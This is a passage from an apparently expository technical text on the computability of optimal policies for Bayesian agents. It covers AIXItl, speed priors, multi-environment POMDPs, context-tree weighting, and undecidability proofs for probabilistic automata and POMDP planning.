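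Another weakness is that AIXItl may change programs at every step. Suppose only programs p and q have passed the proof test. At the first step, p's claimed value is 0.9, which it would earn if it also chose all later actions. At the second step, p's claimed value is 0, which is valid but uninformative, and q's is 0.1. AIXItl switches to q and may earn only 0.1 instead of 0.9. AIXItl's own claimed values can therefore be invalid, even though every program it follows passed the test. Hutter raises the related problem that a program may be unable to continue a strategy begun by another, and compares this to taking over another player's chess game. He expects AIXItl to approach AIXI's behaviour "in some sense" as t, l and P grow, but does not prove it.

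### Speed priors

Speed priors keep all programs but reduce the weight of slow ones. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), Schmidhuber postulates that everything a certain optimal search cannot compute within time t should have a total prior probability of 1/t. In phase i, the search runs every program of length L ≤ i for 2ⁱ⁻ᴸ steps, so each additional bit halves a program's share of the time.

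*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) compares Schmidhuber's prior with a variant called S_Kt. Like the Solomonoff prior M, both add up contributions from all programs that print a given string. The table compares the contributions of a short, slow program and a longer, faster one that print the same string.

| Prior | Contribution of a program of length L and running time t | L = 10, t = 1,000 | L = 15, t = 10 |
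|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff prior M | 2⁻ᴸ | 9.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| S_Kt | 2⁻ᴸ / t | 9.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Schmidhuber's prior | 2⁻²ᴸ / t, up to a constant factor | 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.3 × 10⁻¹¹ |

S_Kt favours the faster program. Schmidhuber's prior favours the shorter one, because its penalty for length is squared.

Unlike M, both speed priors are computable. A very slow program may add a large amount to M at any time, but a speed prior limits how much such a program can contribute. After k phases of the search, the contributions still missing from Schmidhuber's prior total at most 2⁻ᵏ. For a string of n bits, slightly more than 2n phases give a good approximation, and running them takes exponential time. For S_Kt, the known bound on the missing part is weaker, at 2/(k + 1). With this bound, the number of phases needed grows exponentially with n, and the running time grows doubly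 exponentially.

Filan and colleagues also prove that no polynomial-time algorithm approximates either prior to within a fixed relative error ε. They state this for every positive ε, but ε must be below 1, since otherwise the constant 0 would count as an approximation. A short variant of their argument covers every ε in this range. If a polynomial-time approximation existed, one could build a sequence by always choosing the next bit to which it assigns the lower probability. The true prior would then give each chosen bit a conditional probability of at most (1 + ε)/2, so the probability of the first n bits would fall exponentially. But this sequence is computable in polynomial time, and a speed prior gives such a sequence a probability that falls only polynomially, which is a contradiction.

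The worst case does not apply to every sequence. If the data come from a deterministic process that runs in polynomial time, the costs fall:

| Prior | Time in the worst case | Time on a polynomial-time sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidhuber's prior | at most exponential, not polynomial | polynomial |
| S_Kt | at most doubly exponential, not polynomial | at most exponential |

On such sequences, the number of prediction errors each prior makes grows only logarithmically with sequence length. For random data, Filan and colleagues prove a good bound only for S_Kt. If an algorithm can estimate the true probabilities up to a constant factor in polynomial time, the expected extra loss over n predictions is at most of order √(n log n). The same proof method fails for Schmidhuber's prior because of its squared length penalty. For n fair coin flips, it guarantees only that the prior gives the observed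 string a probability of at least about 4⁻ⁿ, while the true probability is 2⁻ⁿ. Whether Schmidhuber's prior predicts random data well remains open.

Fixing the time limit in advance gives a faster predictor than S_Kt. Filan and colleagues cite a 1989 construction by Vladimir Vovk that runs in polynomial time and predicts every measure that meets a chosen polynomial limit on computation time and a logarithmic limit on program length. It may fail on measures that need a larger polynomial time limit. S_Kt covers all polynomial time limits but is not computable in polynomial time.

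These theorems concern prediction without actions, but we can extend S_Kt to environments by letting the programs read the agent's actions. The result is still computable, so truncated search gives ε-optimal policies under the recursive value, which counts every reward received. But a program's contribution to a speed prior shrinks as its running time grows, even if it predicts every percept correctly, so the prior is not a mixture of measures with fixed weights. Printing m percepts takes at least m steps, so for any sequence of actions, the histories of length m have total probability at most 1/m. Schmidhuber similarly derives from his own prior that the universe has a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ of lasting 2ⁿ times longer than it has so far.

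An agent that interprets this missing probability as death is therefore certain that its environment will end. Under the recursive value, the agent gives less weight to later rewards than it would from the discount function alone. The iterative value counts only rewards in histories that never end, so every policy has value 0 and all actions tie. Normalising the prior at each step removes these effects and keeps the prior computable.

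## Why do finite-state environments turn learning into planning with hidden state?

If an agent's environment is one of a finite list of POMDPs, the agent can treat the environment's identity as a hidden part of the state. The list then becomes a single larger POMDP with known probabilities, and an optimal policy for it is Bayes-optimal for the list. Learning which environment the agent is in becomes part of tracking the hidden state.

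### The product construction

Take k POMDPs with the same actions and percepts, n states each, and prior weights w₁, …, wₖ. The combined POMDP has kn states. Each is a pair (i, s), where i is the number of the true environment and s is that environment's current state. It works as follows:

1. At the start, it draws i with probability wᵢ and then draws s from environment i's starting distribution.
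2. After each action, s changes according to environment i's transition probabilities, while i stays the same.
3. The agent receives the percept that environment i produces in state s. It never sees i.

For any sequence of actions, the combined POMDP therefore gives every percept sequence the same probability as the Bayes mixture ξ does. A policy can depend only on actions and percepts, so each policy earns the same expected reward in the combined POMDP as in the mixture, and the same policies are optimal in both.

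The belief state in the combined POMDP has two factors:

b(i, s) = (posterior weight of environment i) × (probability of s if i is the true environment)

The usual belief update changes both factors at once.

The combined POMDP has no transitions between environments, so its description is only about as long as the k original descriptions together. van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges (2023), in *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs*, give this construction for a list of MDPs with equal prior weights. Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, give a version for POMDPs. They also prove that any such list can be rewritten so that its members differ only in their transitions and rewards, or only in their observations and rewards. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* represents the list as one POMDP with several possible starting states,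 which makes uncertainty about the environment's rules equivalent to uncertainty about its starting state.

Bayesian reinforcement learning uses the same idea for an MDP with unknown transition probabilities. *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (2013) describes learning such an MDP as planning in a known POMDP whose state includes the hidden dynamics. If the unknown probabilities can take any value from 0 to 1, this POMDP has infinitely many states, and *Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Large Structured Domains* (2012) notes that few algorithms can handle such POMDPs. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) instead adds the whole history to the observed state, which also produces infinitely many states.

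### Two small MDPs and one belief update

Suppose an agent stands outside a door and has two keys. In environment 1, the left key opens the door with probability 0.8 and the right key with probability 0.2. In environment 2, these probabilities are reversed. If the door opens, the agent is inside and receives a reward of 1. Its next action, whatever it is, takes it outside again without a reward. The agent always sees whether it is inside or outside, so each environment is an MDP with two states. The combined POMDP has four:

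| Current state | After the left key | After the right key |
|---|---|---|
| (1, outside) | (1, inside) with 0.8, (1, outside) with 0.2 | (1, inside) with 0.2, (1, outside) with 0.8 |
| (2, outside) | (2, inside) with 0.2, (2, outside) with 0.8 | (2, inside) with 0.8, (2, outside) with 0.2 |
| (1, inside) | (1, outside) | (1, outside) |
| (2, inside) | (2, outside) | (2, outside) |

Let environment 1 have prior weight 0.8. The agent starts outside, tries the left key, and the door stays shut.

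| State | Belief at the start | After the action, before looking | After seeing "outside" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, outside) | 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5 |
| (1, inside) | 0 | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0 |
| (2, outside) | 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5 |
| (2, inside) | 0 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0 |

The divisor 0.32 is the probability of this percept under the Bayes mixture. One failure has reduced the weight of environment 1 from 0.8 to 0.5, so the two keys are now equally good.

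Each try either multiplies or divides the odds of environment 1 by 4. The best policy uses the key that suits the more probable environment. To follow it, the agent must keep a running count of the evidence for and against environment 1, and this count has no upper limit. In either MDP alone, a table with one action for each state would be enough. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* points out that an infinite-horizon policy for a POMDP may have no finite representation. Here a short program still computes the policy, because it only has to compare the count with zero.

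The recent papers on lists of POMDPs mostly optimise for the worst environment on the list instead of using a prior, and this can change the best policy. With one try left and weight 0.8 on environment 1, a Bayes-optimal agent uses the left key and succeeds with probability 0.68. Either key alone guarantees a success probability of only 0.2, while choosing between them by a fair coin flip guarantees 0.5. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* notes that worst-case planning can require such randomisation, which is never necessary when there is a prior.

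The Bayesian and worst-case goals coincide if the agent must reach a target with probability 1. An average of probabilities equals 1 only if each of them does, so under any prior that gives every environment a positive weight, the agent must reach the target with probability 1 in every environment. This is why van der Vegt and colleagues can use equal weights in a worst-case problem.

### Exact and near-optimal policies for a finite list

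If the prior weights, probabilities, rewards and discount factor are all rational numbers, a program can compute every value over a finite horizon exactly and recognise ties. Bovy and colleagues describe the standard method, which represents each plan for the remaining steps by an α-vector, a list of the plan's values from each hidden state. The plan's value under a belief is the average of these values, weighted by the belief.

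With one try left at the door, the left key has values 0.8 and 0.2 in the two environments, and the right key has values 0.2 and 0.8. If the two environments are equally likely, each key has an average value of ½. These value vectors do not depend on the prior, so the program can use the same ones for every prior over the list.

A plan for t steps consists of a first action and, for each possible observation, a plan for the remaining t − 1 steps. With two actions and two observations, there are 2 plans for one step, 8 for two steps, 128 for three, 32,768 for four and about two billion for five. Discarding a plan doesn't change the optimal value if another plan that is kept does at least as well from every hidden state.

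The truncated search described earlier can compute ε-optimal policies over an infinite discounted horizon. Bovy and colleagues build on a more selective method, heuristic search value iteration, which keeps a lower and an upper bound on the optimal value. It explores the actions with the highest upper bounds and the observations that lead to the widest gaps between the bounds. It stops when the gap at the starting belief is at most ε.

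This stopping rule guarantees less than our definition of ε-optimality requires. It allows a gap of ε/γᵗ at a belief t steps ahead, or about 10ε after 22 steps when γ = 0.9. To stay near-optimal after every history, the agent has to repeat the search from its current belief, using the tighter tolerance described earlier.

### Exactly optimal policies for one fixed POMDP

The classical undecidability results for infinite horizons concern problems that take the POMDP as input. They do not settle whether a single finite POMDP with discounting can lack a computable optimal policy, and no published theorem appears to do so. The earlier examples of uncomputable policies used environments that run a program for an unlimited time, which a finite-state environment cannot do directly.

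The closest result is about probabilistic finite automata, which read a string of symbols, move at random between finitely many states as they read, and accept if they end in a designated state. We can view such an automaton as a POMDP in which the agent chooses the symbols and observes nothing. Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, constructs a single seven-state automaton and lets only the starting distribution vary. No algorithm can decide from that distribution whether any string is accepted with probability above 1/7.

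The theorem involves neither discounting nor optimal actions, but its proof suggests a POMDP with no computable optimal policy. Rote represents pairs of words by matrices, so that joining words corresponds to multiplying matrices. The first pair encodes the input of a computation, and some string of further pairs makes the two words equal exactly if the computation halts. An environment can build up the first pair letter by letter, and the agent's belief then becomes the required starting distribution. This suggests the following construction:

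1. The environment contains two hidden automata. It displays random letters, and each letter moves both automata. Some sequences of letters spell out a program n.
2. The agent chooses action A to continue with the first automaton or action B to continue with the second. The first has a string with an acceptance probability above a cutpoint λ exactly if program n halts with output 0. The second has one exactly if program n halts with output 1.
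3. The agent feeds symbols to the chosen automaton without seeing its state, and may stop at any time. If it stops in an accepting state, it gains 1 − λ. If it stops in any other state, it loses λ. If it never stops, it gets 0.

The expected reward for stopping is the acceptance probability minus λ. Discounting makes this number smaller but does not change its sign. Action A is therefore worth more than 0 exactly if program n outputs 0, and action B exactly if it outputs 1. An optimal policy would separate these two groups of programs, which no computable policy can do. (Adding a constant to every reward and rescaling brings the rewards into the range from 0 to 1 without changing any preference.)

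This is our own sketch, not a published proof. The step that most needs checking converts all the matrices, including those for the displayed letters, into transition probabilities. Rote cites a general theorem of Turakainen (1969) for such conversions. If the sketch is right, restricting the environment to finitely many states does not make exactly optimal infinite-horizon policies computable.

### All finite POMDPs with rational parameters

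A program can list all finite POMDPs with rational parameters because each has a finite description. So, as with other listable classes, ε-optimal policies are computable under geometric discounting if the prior weights are computable and sum to one. But the mixture of all these POMDPs is not equivalent to any single finite POMDP.

Suppose that a POMDP with N states gave the same percept probabilities as the mixture. For each j from 1 to N + 1, the class contains an environment that shows a star at every j-th step, whatever the agent does. After enough stars at this interval, the mixture assigns a probability of at least 0.9 to the next star arriving exactly j steps later, if the agent keeps repeating one action. In the POMDP, this probability is an average over the N hidden states, so at least one state must assign 0.9 or more to the same event. No state can do so for two different intervals,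 because the two probabilities would sum to at least 1.8. The POMDP therefore needs at least N + 1 states, a contradiction.

For some computable priors over this class, exactly optimal policies are uncomputable even over a finite horizon, if the horizon's length is an input. The argument for primitive-recursive environments carries over with a small change. Each environment displays one particular number n, instead of a random program number, and has the result of running program n for k steps built in, so it needs only finitely many states. The swapped copies also remain finite, because they only need to remember whether the display has just ended.

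### Suffix trees of bounded depth

Some classes limit how far back an environment's memory reaches. A prediction suffix tree predicts the next bit from a context of recent bits, whose length depends on the bits themselves. For example, the context may be only the last bit if that bit was 1, but the last two bits if it was 0. Each context has its own probability that the next bit is 1. If no context is longer than D bits, the last D bits can serve as an observed state. If the probabilities also come from a fixed finite set of fractions, the class is a finite list of MDPs.

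The list grows very quickly with depth. Even before we choose any probabilities, there are 2 trees of depth at most 1, then 5, 26, 677 and 458,330 for depths 2 to 5. Each number is one more than the square of the previous one. So merging the list into one POMDP is possible in principle but useless in practice for larger depths.

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, let each context's probability take any value between 0 and 1 and average over these values with the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) estimator. After a zeros and b ones in a context, the estimated probability that the next bit is 1 is

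(b + ½) / (a + b + 1)

We can treat each tree with its estimators as one environment, so the class still has finitely many members. These environments are no longer finite-state, because the counts can grow without limit. But all probabilities are rational, so a program can still compute exact policies over a finite horizon.

The table compares the three classes, assuming rational rewards and, where the horizon is infinite, geometric discounting with a rational factor. The prior weights for the finite list and the suffix trees are also assumed to be rational.

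| Class | Exactly optimal, finite horizon | ε-optimal, infinite horizon | Exactly optimal, infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite list of finite POMDPs | computable | computable | not always computable, if the sketch above is right |
| All finite POMDPs with rational parameters | uncomputable for some computable priors | computable | uncomputable for some computable priors |
| Suffix trees of bounded depth with KT estimators | computable | computable | no known result |

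### Updating a doubly exponential mixture in linear time

Computing the suffix-tree mixture one tree at a time takes on the order of 2 to the power 2ᴰ operations. Context-tree weighting, an algorithm that Veness and colleagues adapt to agents, gives exactly the same result in time proportional to D for each new bit. It uses one complete binary tree, in which every node stands for a context and stores the counts of zeros and ones seen there. Let K be the probability that the KT estimator at a node gives to the bits seen in that context. At the deepest nodes, the weighted probability P is equal to K. At every other node it is

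P = ½ · K + ½ · P₀ · P₁

where P₀ and P₁ are the weighted probabilities of the two nodes below. The first term covers the trees that stop at this node, and the second covers those that split further. Multiplying out P₀ · P₁ gives one term for every combination of a subtree on one side with a subtree on the other, so the value at the root is the sum over all trees. Larger trees receive smaller prior weights.

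Suppose that D is 1, the starting context is 0 and the next bits are 1, 0, 1, 0. The undivided tree sees two zeros and two ones, to which its estimator gives the probability 3/128. The divided tree sees two ones after 0 and two zeros after 1. Each of these pairs has probability 3/8, which makes 9/64 in total. The mixture is

½ · 3/128 + ½ · 9/64 = 21/256

The posterior weight of the divided tree has risen from ½ to 6/7. The divided tree gives the next bit a 5/6 probability of being 1 and the undivided tree gives it ½, so the mixture probability of a 1 is 11/14, or about 0.79.

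A new bit changes the counts only along one path from the root to a deepest node, so the update takes time linear in the tree's depth. In the agent version, the context includes the bits that encode actions, but the algorithm does not predict them. Veness and colleagues use a separate tree for each bit of the percept, so the update time also grows in proportion to the number of percept bits, but not with the length of the history.

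### Why planning remains expensive

A mixture that is efficient to update does not reduce the number of possible futures. In a partially observable version of Pac-Man, Veness and colleagues use four actions, 24-bit percepts and contexts of at least 96 bits. Updating the mixture after a percept changes about 2,600 nodes, but an exact four-step search would have (4 · 2²⁴)⁴ paths, or about 2 × 10³¹, because the mixture gives every percept a positive probability.

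They therefore sample futures with a method called ρUCT, and use 500 simulations per decision while the agent learns. Each simulation starts from the current history and draws percepts from the mixture. At a history h in the search tree, it takes the action with the highest score:

(estimated value, scaled to lie between 0 and 1) + C · √(log T(h) / T(ha))

T(h) counts how often earlier simulations have visited the history h, and T(ha) counts how often they have tried the action a there. The second term favours actions with few trials, and the constant C sets its weight. Beyond the stored tree, the simulation chooses actions at random until it reaches the horizon. The program then includes the total reward in the averages along the path.

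The program must also update the mixture during each simulation, because the agent would learn from the simulated percepts if they were real. Without these updates, the search would ignore the value of information. After each simulation, the program reverses the updates to restore the original mixture. Fast inference therefore speeds up each simulation, but does not determine how many simulations the agent needs.

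As the number of simulations grows, the estimates converge with probability one to the exact finite-horizon values, but this gives no useful error bound for 500 simulations. The experiments used search horizons of only 2 to 12 steps, so the search could miss information whose benefits came later. Veness and colleagues compensated by making the agent take random actions during learning, less and less often over time.

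The agent performed at least as well as the learning algorithms U-Tree and Active-LZ in every domain where Veness and colleagues compared them. These results show that the learned model was useful for choosing actions, but they do not measure how far the agent's choices were from Bayes-optimal ones.

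## Why is infinite-horizon planning with hidden state undecidable?

The searches described so far all stop at a finite horizon. With an infinite horizon, a planner has to consider plans of every length, and in some POMDPs the only good plans are extremely long. Whether a good plan exists can depend on whether a given program ever halts, so no algorithm can answer the question for every POMDP. Discounting leaves very long plans with little value, but not zero, so exact questions remain undecidable even though near-optimal policies are computable.

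### Plans as words

The undecidability proofs use the probabilistic finite automata (PFAs) from the previous section, which Michael Rabin introduced in 1963. Chatterjee and Chmelík (2013), in *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics*, treat PFAs as "blind" POMDPs, in which the agent observes nothing. The agent's actions are the letters the automaton reads, and the agent's plan is a finite sequence of letters, called a word. The acceptance probability of a word is the probability that the automaton is in an accepting state after reading it.

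A PFA with only two states, 0 and 1, already shows what makes these problems hard. It starts in state 0 and accepts in state 1. Each letter x is either 0 or 1. When the automaton reads x, it tosses a fair coin, stays where it is on heads and moves to state x on tails. If p is the probability of being in state 1, reading x changes it to

p′ = (p + x)/2

Reading 1, 1, 0 takes p from 0 to ½, then ¾, then ⅜. In binary, these values are 0.1, 0.11 and 0.011. Each new letter goes directly after the point and shifts the earlier letters one place right, so p records the whole word in reverse. An environment with two states can therefore have infinitely many belief states, and a belief can store an unlimited amount of information. The automaton itself is only ever in state 0 or state 1, so it has no access to this record, which affects only the probability of acceptance.

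The emptiness problem is to decide whether a given PFA accepts some word with probability above a given threshold λ. The name refers to the set of such words, which may be empty. The two-state automaton accepts a word of n ones with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, so such a word exists for every λ below 1. No algorithm can solve this problem for all PFAs.

### An exact comparison of two strings

Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda proved this in 1969. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* (Rote, 2024) reports that later authors almost always credit the result to Azaria Paz, whose 1971 book reproduced the proof. The proof starts from Post's correspondence problem, in which we are given a list of pairs of words and must choose a sequence of pairs, with repetitions allowed, whose left-hand words join to form the same string as their right-hand words. For the pairs (1, 101), (10, 00) and (011,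 11), the sequence 1, 3, 2, 3 works, because both sides give 101110011. No algorithm can decide for every list whether such a sequence exists.

Two copies of the two-state automaton turn this into a question about probabilities. For every pair the agent chooses, one copy reads the left-hand word and the other reads the right-hand word. Let φ and ψ be their acceptance probabilities. Each probability records a string, so φ = ψ exactly if the two strings are equal. (This requires an extra 1 in front of every symbol, because zeros at the start of a string would leave the probability at 0.)

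A larger automaton can test whether φ and ψ are equal. With probability ½, it runs both copies and accepts if both accept. With probability ¼, it runs the left-hand automaton twice, independently, and accepts unless both runs accept. With the remaining probability ¼, it does the same with the right-hand automaton. Its acceptance probability is

½ · φψ + ¼ · (1 − φ²) + ¼ · (1 − ψ²) = ½ − ¼ · (φ − ψ)²

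This reaches ½ exactly if φ = ψ, so no algorithm can decide whether the automaton accepts some word with probability at least ½. With a small change to the automaton, the same holds for probability more than ½.

The proof depends on tiny differences in acceptance probability. Two 20-digit binary fractions may differ by only 2⁻²⁰, which lowers the acceptance probability by 2⁻⁴², less than one in a trillion. The proof therefore does not show whether an algorithm could roughly estimate the best acceptance probability.

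### A computation record that the environment checks

A second proof also rules out computing rough estimates. *On the Complexity of Space Bounded Interactive Proofs* (Condon and Lipton, 1989) studies what a verifier with finite memory and random bits can check when a prover supplies the evidence. In planning terms, the agent is the prover and the environment is the verifier. The agent's word is supposed to record a halting computation, and the environment accepts only if the record appears correct.

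The computation runs on a machine with two counters, which at each step can test whether a counter is zero and add or subtract 1. Marvin Minsky showed in 1961 that such machines can compute anything a Turing machine can, so no algorithm can decide whether a given one halts when both counters start at 0. The record lists the counters and the machine's internal state after every step. For example, 00011q means that the counters are at 3 and 2 and the machine is in internal state q.

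A finite automaton can check the format, the starting values, the sequence of internal states and the final halt. It cannot check the counters directly, because it would have to compare blocks of unlimited length. Rūsiņš Freivalds had found a way around this in 1981, using a contest between two imaginary players. In Rote's version, the blocks have i and j symbols:

- Player "Different" tosses one coin 2i times and another coin 2j times.
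- Player "Same" tosses two coins i + j times each.

A player is lucky if at least one of their coins comes up heads on every toss. If exactly one player is lucky, that player's name is the verdict. Otherwise there is no verdict, which is by far the most common result.

If the blocks are equally long, all four coins are tossed the same number of times and both verdicts are equally likely. If i = 10 and j = 22, the two coins for "Different" are tossed 20 and 44 times, and the two for "Same" are tossed 32 times each. "Different" is lucky with probability about 2⁻²⁰ and "Same" with probability about 2⁻³¹, so the verdict "Different" is about 2,000 times as likely. The automaton also tracks i − j modulo 12 and declares "Different" at once if the remainder is not 0. Unequal blocks that pass this check differ by at least 12 symbols, which guarantees a ratio of at least 2¹¹ = 2,048.

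The automaton runs one such contest for each pair of counter values that should match, allowing for steps that add or subtract 1. It counts one vote for the record if all the verdicts are "Same" and one vote against if all are "Different". The two kinds of vote are equally likely for a true record, but if the record has any error in the counters, a vote against is at least 2,048 times as likely as a vote for.

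The agent can submit the record again and again. The automaton accepts for good after the first vote for a record and rejects for good after ten votes against. This gives two cases:

- If the machine halts, the agent can keep repeating the true record. Ten votes against arrive before one vote for with probability 2⁻¹⁰, so with enough repetitions the acceptance probability exceeds 0.99.
- If the machine never halts, every record is false. A vote for then arrives before ten votes against with a probability of at most about 10/2,049, or 0.5 per cent.

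By replacing 12 and 10 with other constants, we can make the first probability as close to 1 and the second as close to 0 as we like. Rote shows that emptiness is undecidable for any fixed threshold strictly between 0 and 1, even if the PFA has only two letters and its only source of randomness is a fair coin.

The successful plans are extremely long. Rote estimates that if the machine halts after m steps, the agent needs roughly 5 · 4^(m²) copies of the record. For m = 10, that is about 8 × 10⁶⁰ copies.

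The undecidable task is to tell apart PFAs that accept some word with probability at least 1 − ε from PFAs that accept all words with probability at most ε. Chatterjee and Chmelík describe the first case as accepting all words with probability at least 1 − ε, but that task would be easy, because checking a single word would settle it.

### From words to plans and policies

In *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*, Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) extended these results to planning. Their plan-existence problem is to decide whether some plan succeeds with probability above a given threshold. If success means reaching an accepting state, this includes the emptiness problem as a special case, so it is undecidable. Allowing observations doesn't make the problem decidable, because an algorithm for all POMDPs must also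 handle blind ones.

They also proved that policy existence is undecidable, meaning whether some policy achieves more than a given expected reward. Different rewards give the result for different criteria:

- **Total reward without discounting.** The environment pays 1 once, when the automaton accepts for good. The expected total reward of a plan is then its acceptance probability.
- **Long-run average reward.** The environment pays 1 at every step after acceptance. The expected average reward is again the acceptance probability.
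- **Discounted reward.** Paying 1 for acceptance is not enough here, because the value of a plan also depends on its length. The stopping game from the previous section, which pays 1 − λ for stopping in an accepting state, −λ for stopping in any other and 0 for never stopping, solves this problem.

Suppose that an agent in the stopping game feeds in a word w of n letters and then stops. With P(w) for the acceptance probability, its expected discounted reward is proportional to

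γⁿ · (P(w) − λ)

The sign does not depend on γⁿ, so the optimal value is above 0 exactly when some word is accepted with probability above λ. An algorithm for the discounted threshold problem would therefore solve the emptiness problem.

The theorem of Madani and colleagues covers state avoidance too, where the agent tries to stay out of certain bad states for ever.

### Averages that no program can approximate

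Without discounting, the probability gap in Condon and Lipton's proof also rules out approximation. In *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Christopher Lusena, Judy Goldsmith and Martin Mundhenk prove that no computable function approximates the best long-run average reward of a POMDP, even if the POMDP is blind.

Here, an ε-approximation must achieve at least 1 − ε times the best possible value. The automaton can be built so that the best average reward is at least 0.9 if the machine halts and at most 0.1 if it does not. With ε = ½, an approximation would return at least 0.45 in the first case and at most 0.1 in the second, and so would solve the halting problem. The same construction also rules out any method with a guaranteed absolute error below 0.4.

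They summarize the construction by saying that if the machine halts, exactly one policy does well and all others do badly. The proof doesn't need this, and it isn't true of Rote's version, where the accepting state is permanent, so an agent that has repeated the true record often enough can do anything afterwards.

A program can still find good policies. In every finite POMDP, for any ε > 0, some finite-memory policy comes within ε of the best average reward. The program can list all such policies and compute the average reward of each exactly, since a POMDP under a fixed finite-memory policy is just a finite Markov chain. The highest average found so far converges to the optimum from below, but the program can't determine how far below the optimum it still is. The best average reward is lower semicomputable but not computable, like the Solomonoff prior.

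### Success arbitrarily close to 1

Another question is whether the agent can bring its probability of success arbitrarily close to 1. A PFA has value 1 if, for every ε > 0, it accepts some word with probability above 1 − ε. Fijalkow (2014), in *What is known about the Value 1 Problem for Probabilistic Automata?*, credits Hugo Gimbert and Youssouf Oualhadj with proving in 2010 that it is undecidable whether a PFA has value 1.

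Whether the following game has value 1 depends on a parameter x. In each round, a fair coin that the agent can't see selects the left or the right track. The agent presses a button n times and then ends the round. Each press works with probability x on the left track and 1 − x on the right. If every press has worked, the agent wins on the left track and loses on the right. If any press has failed, a new round begins.

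The agent wins a round with probability ½ · xⁿ and loses it with probability ½ · (1 − x)ⁿ. Over many rounds, its probability of winning the game therefore approaches

xⁿ / (xⁿ + (1 − x)ⁿ)

With x = 0.6, the probability of winning is 0.6 for one press per round, 0.88 for five, 0.98 for ten and 0.9997 for twenty. No plan guarantees a win, but the agent can bring the probability as close to 1 as it wants by pressing more times per round. More presses also make the game longer, and with twenty per round it lasts about 55,000 rounds on average. If x is at most ½, no plan wins with probability above ½.

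To prove undecidability, we replace each press of the button with a word that the agent feeds to a PFA. On the left track, the press works if the PFA accepts the word, and on the right track it works if the PFA does not. If the PFA accepts some word with probability above ½, the agent can use that word for every press and the game has value 1. If no such word exists, the agent is at least as likely to lose each round as to win it, whatever words it uses, so its overall chance of winning never exceeds ½. An algorithm that decides whether the game has value 1 would therefore solve the emptiness problem for the threshold ½. *Deciding the Value 1 Problem of Probabilistic Leaktight Automata* (2011) proves that the value 1 problem remains undecidable even if the PFA has only one probabilistic transition.

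It is much easier to decide whether some word succeeds with probability exactly 1. The answer depends only on which states are possible after each letter, not on how likely they are, and n states have only finitely many subsets. Chatterjee and Chmelík report that this problem is PSPACE-complete for PFAs.

The difference between certainty and near-certainty also matters when the agent plays forever. Chatterjee and Chmelík ask whether some policy achieves a long-run average reward of 1 with probability 1. If the policy must have finite memory, the problem is EXPTIME-complete, and a POMDP with |S| states and |A| actions needs at most 2^(3|S| + |A|) memory states. If memory is unlimited, the problem is undecidable, by a reduction from the value-1 problem. An agent with unlimited memory can attempt a task repeatedly with failure probabilities of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. These probabilities have a finite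 sum, so with probability 1 the agent fails only finitely often, and those failures don't affect the long-run average.

### Levels in the arithmetical hierarchy

A program can confirm that some word has an acceptance probability above λ by trying all words in order of length and computing each probability exactly, so the emptiness problem is in Sigma-1. The problem is also Sigma-1-hard, because Condon and Lipton's construction turns every instance of the halting problem into an instance of the emptiness problem. The same holds for total reward if rewards are non-negative, and for average reward, where the program searches the finite-memory policies.

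The discounted threshold problem is at the same level, although a program can approximate the discounted value itself to any accuracy.

For state avoidance, a program can compute the highest probability of staying safe for n steps, which never rises as n grows. If for every n some policy stays safe for n steps with probability at least q, then a compactness argument, which requires finitely many actions and observations, shows that some policy stays safe forever with probability at least q. So a program can refute every false claim that such a policy exists, but it can't confirm every true one.

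Deciding whether the value is 1 is harder. The value is 1 if, for every k, some word has an acceptance probability above 1 − 1/k, which is a Pi-2 statement. Fijalkow describes the problem as Sigma-2-complete, citing a 2013 paper by Rohit Chadha, Prasad Sistla and Mahesh Viswanathan. But a Pi-2 problem cannot be Sigma-2-complete, because the two levels would then coincide. The description fits the complementary problem of whether the value is below 1, so the value-1 problem is Pi-2-complete.

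| Question, with the POMDP as input | Level | Approximating the optimal value |
|---|---|---|
| Does some plan succeed with probability above q? | Sigma-1-complete | only from below |
| Does some policy have an expected total reward above q? (no discounting, non-negative rewards) | Sigma-1-complete | only from below |
| Does some policy have an average reward above q? | Sigma-1-complete | only from below |
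| Does some policy have an expected discounted reward above q? | Sigma-1-complete | to any accuracy |
| Can some policy avoid the bad states for ever with probability at least q? | Pi-1 | from above |
| Can success be brought arbitrarily close to 1? | Pi-2-complete | only from below |
| Does some plan succeed with probability exactly 1? (no observations) | decidable, PSPACE-complete | not needed |

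### The conflict over near-optimal discounted policies

The truncation argument contradicts the claim in the survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) that even near-optimal solutions to discounted POMDPs are undecidable. The claim seems to come from a 1999 abstract by Madani and colleagues, since the survey appeared in the same year and Hanks is an author of both. The abstract lists discounted reward among the undecidable criteria and adds that the results apply to "corresponding approximation problems as well", without exception. The journal version, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003), limits the approximation claim to undiscounted objectives, which makes it consistent with the truncation argument.

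Condon and Lipton's automaton shows why both can be true. Suppose the environment gives a reward of 1 at every step after acceptance, γ = 0.99, and we scale values so that a constant reward of 1 has value 1. Rewards after the next 459 steps then carry less than 1 per cent of the total weight. If the counter machine halts after ten steps, the agent needs about 8 × 10⁶⁰ copies of the record to be accepted with probability 0.99, so the value of that plan is positive but negligible. An agent can therefore ignore the task and still be ε-optimal for ε = 0.01, whether or not the machine halts.

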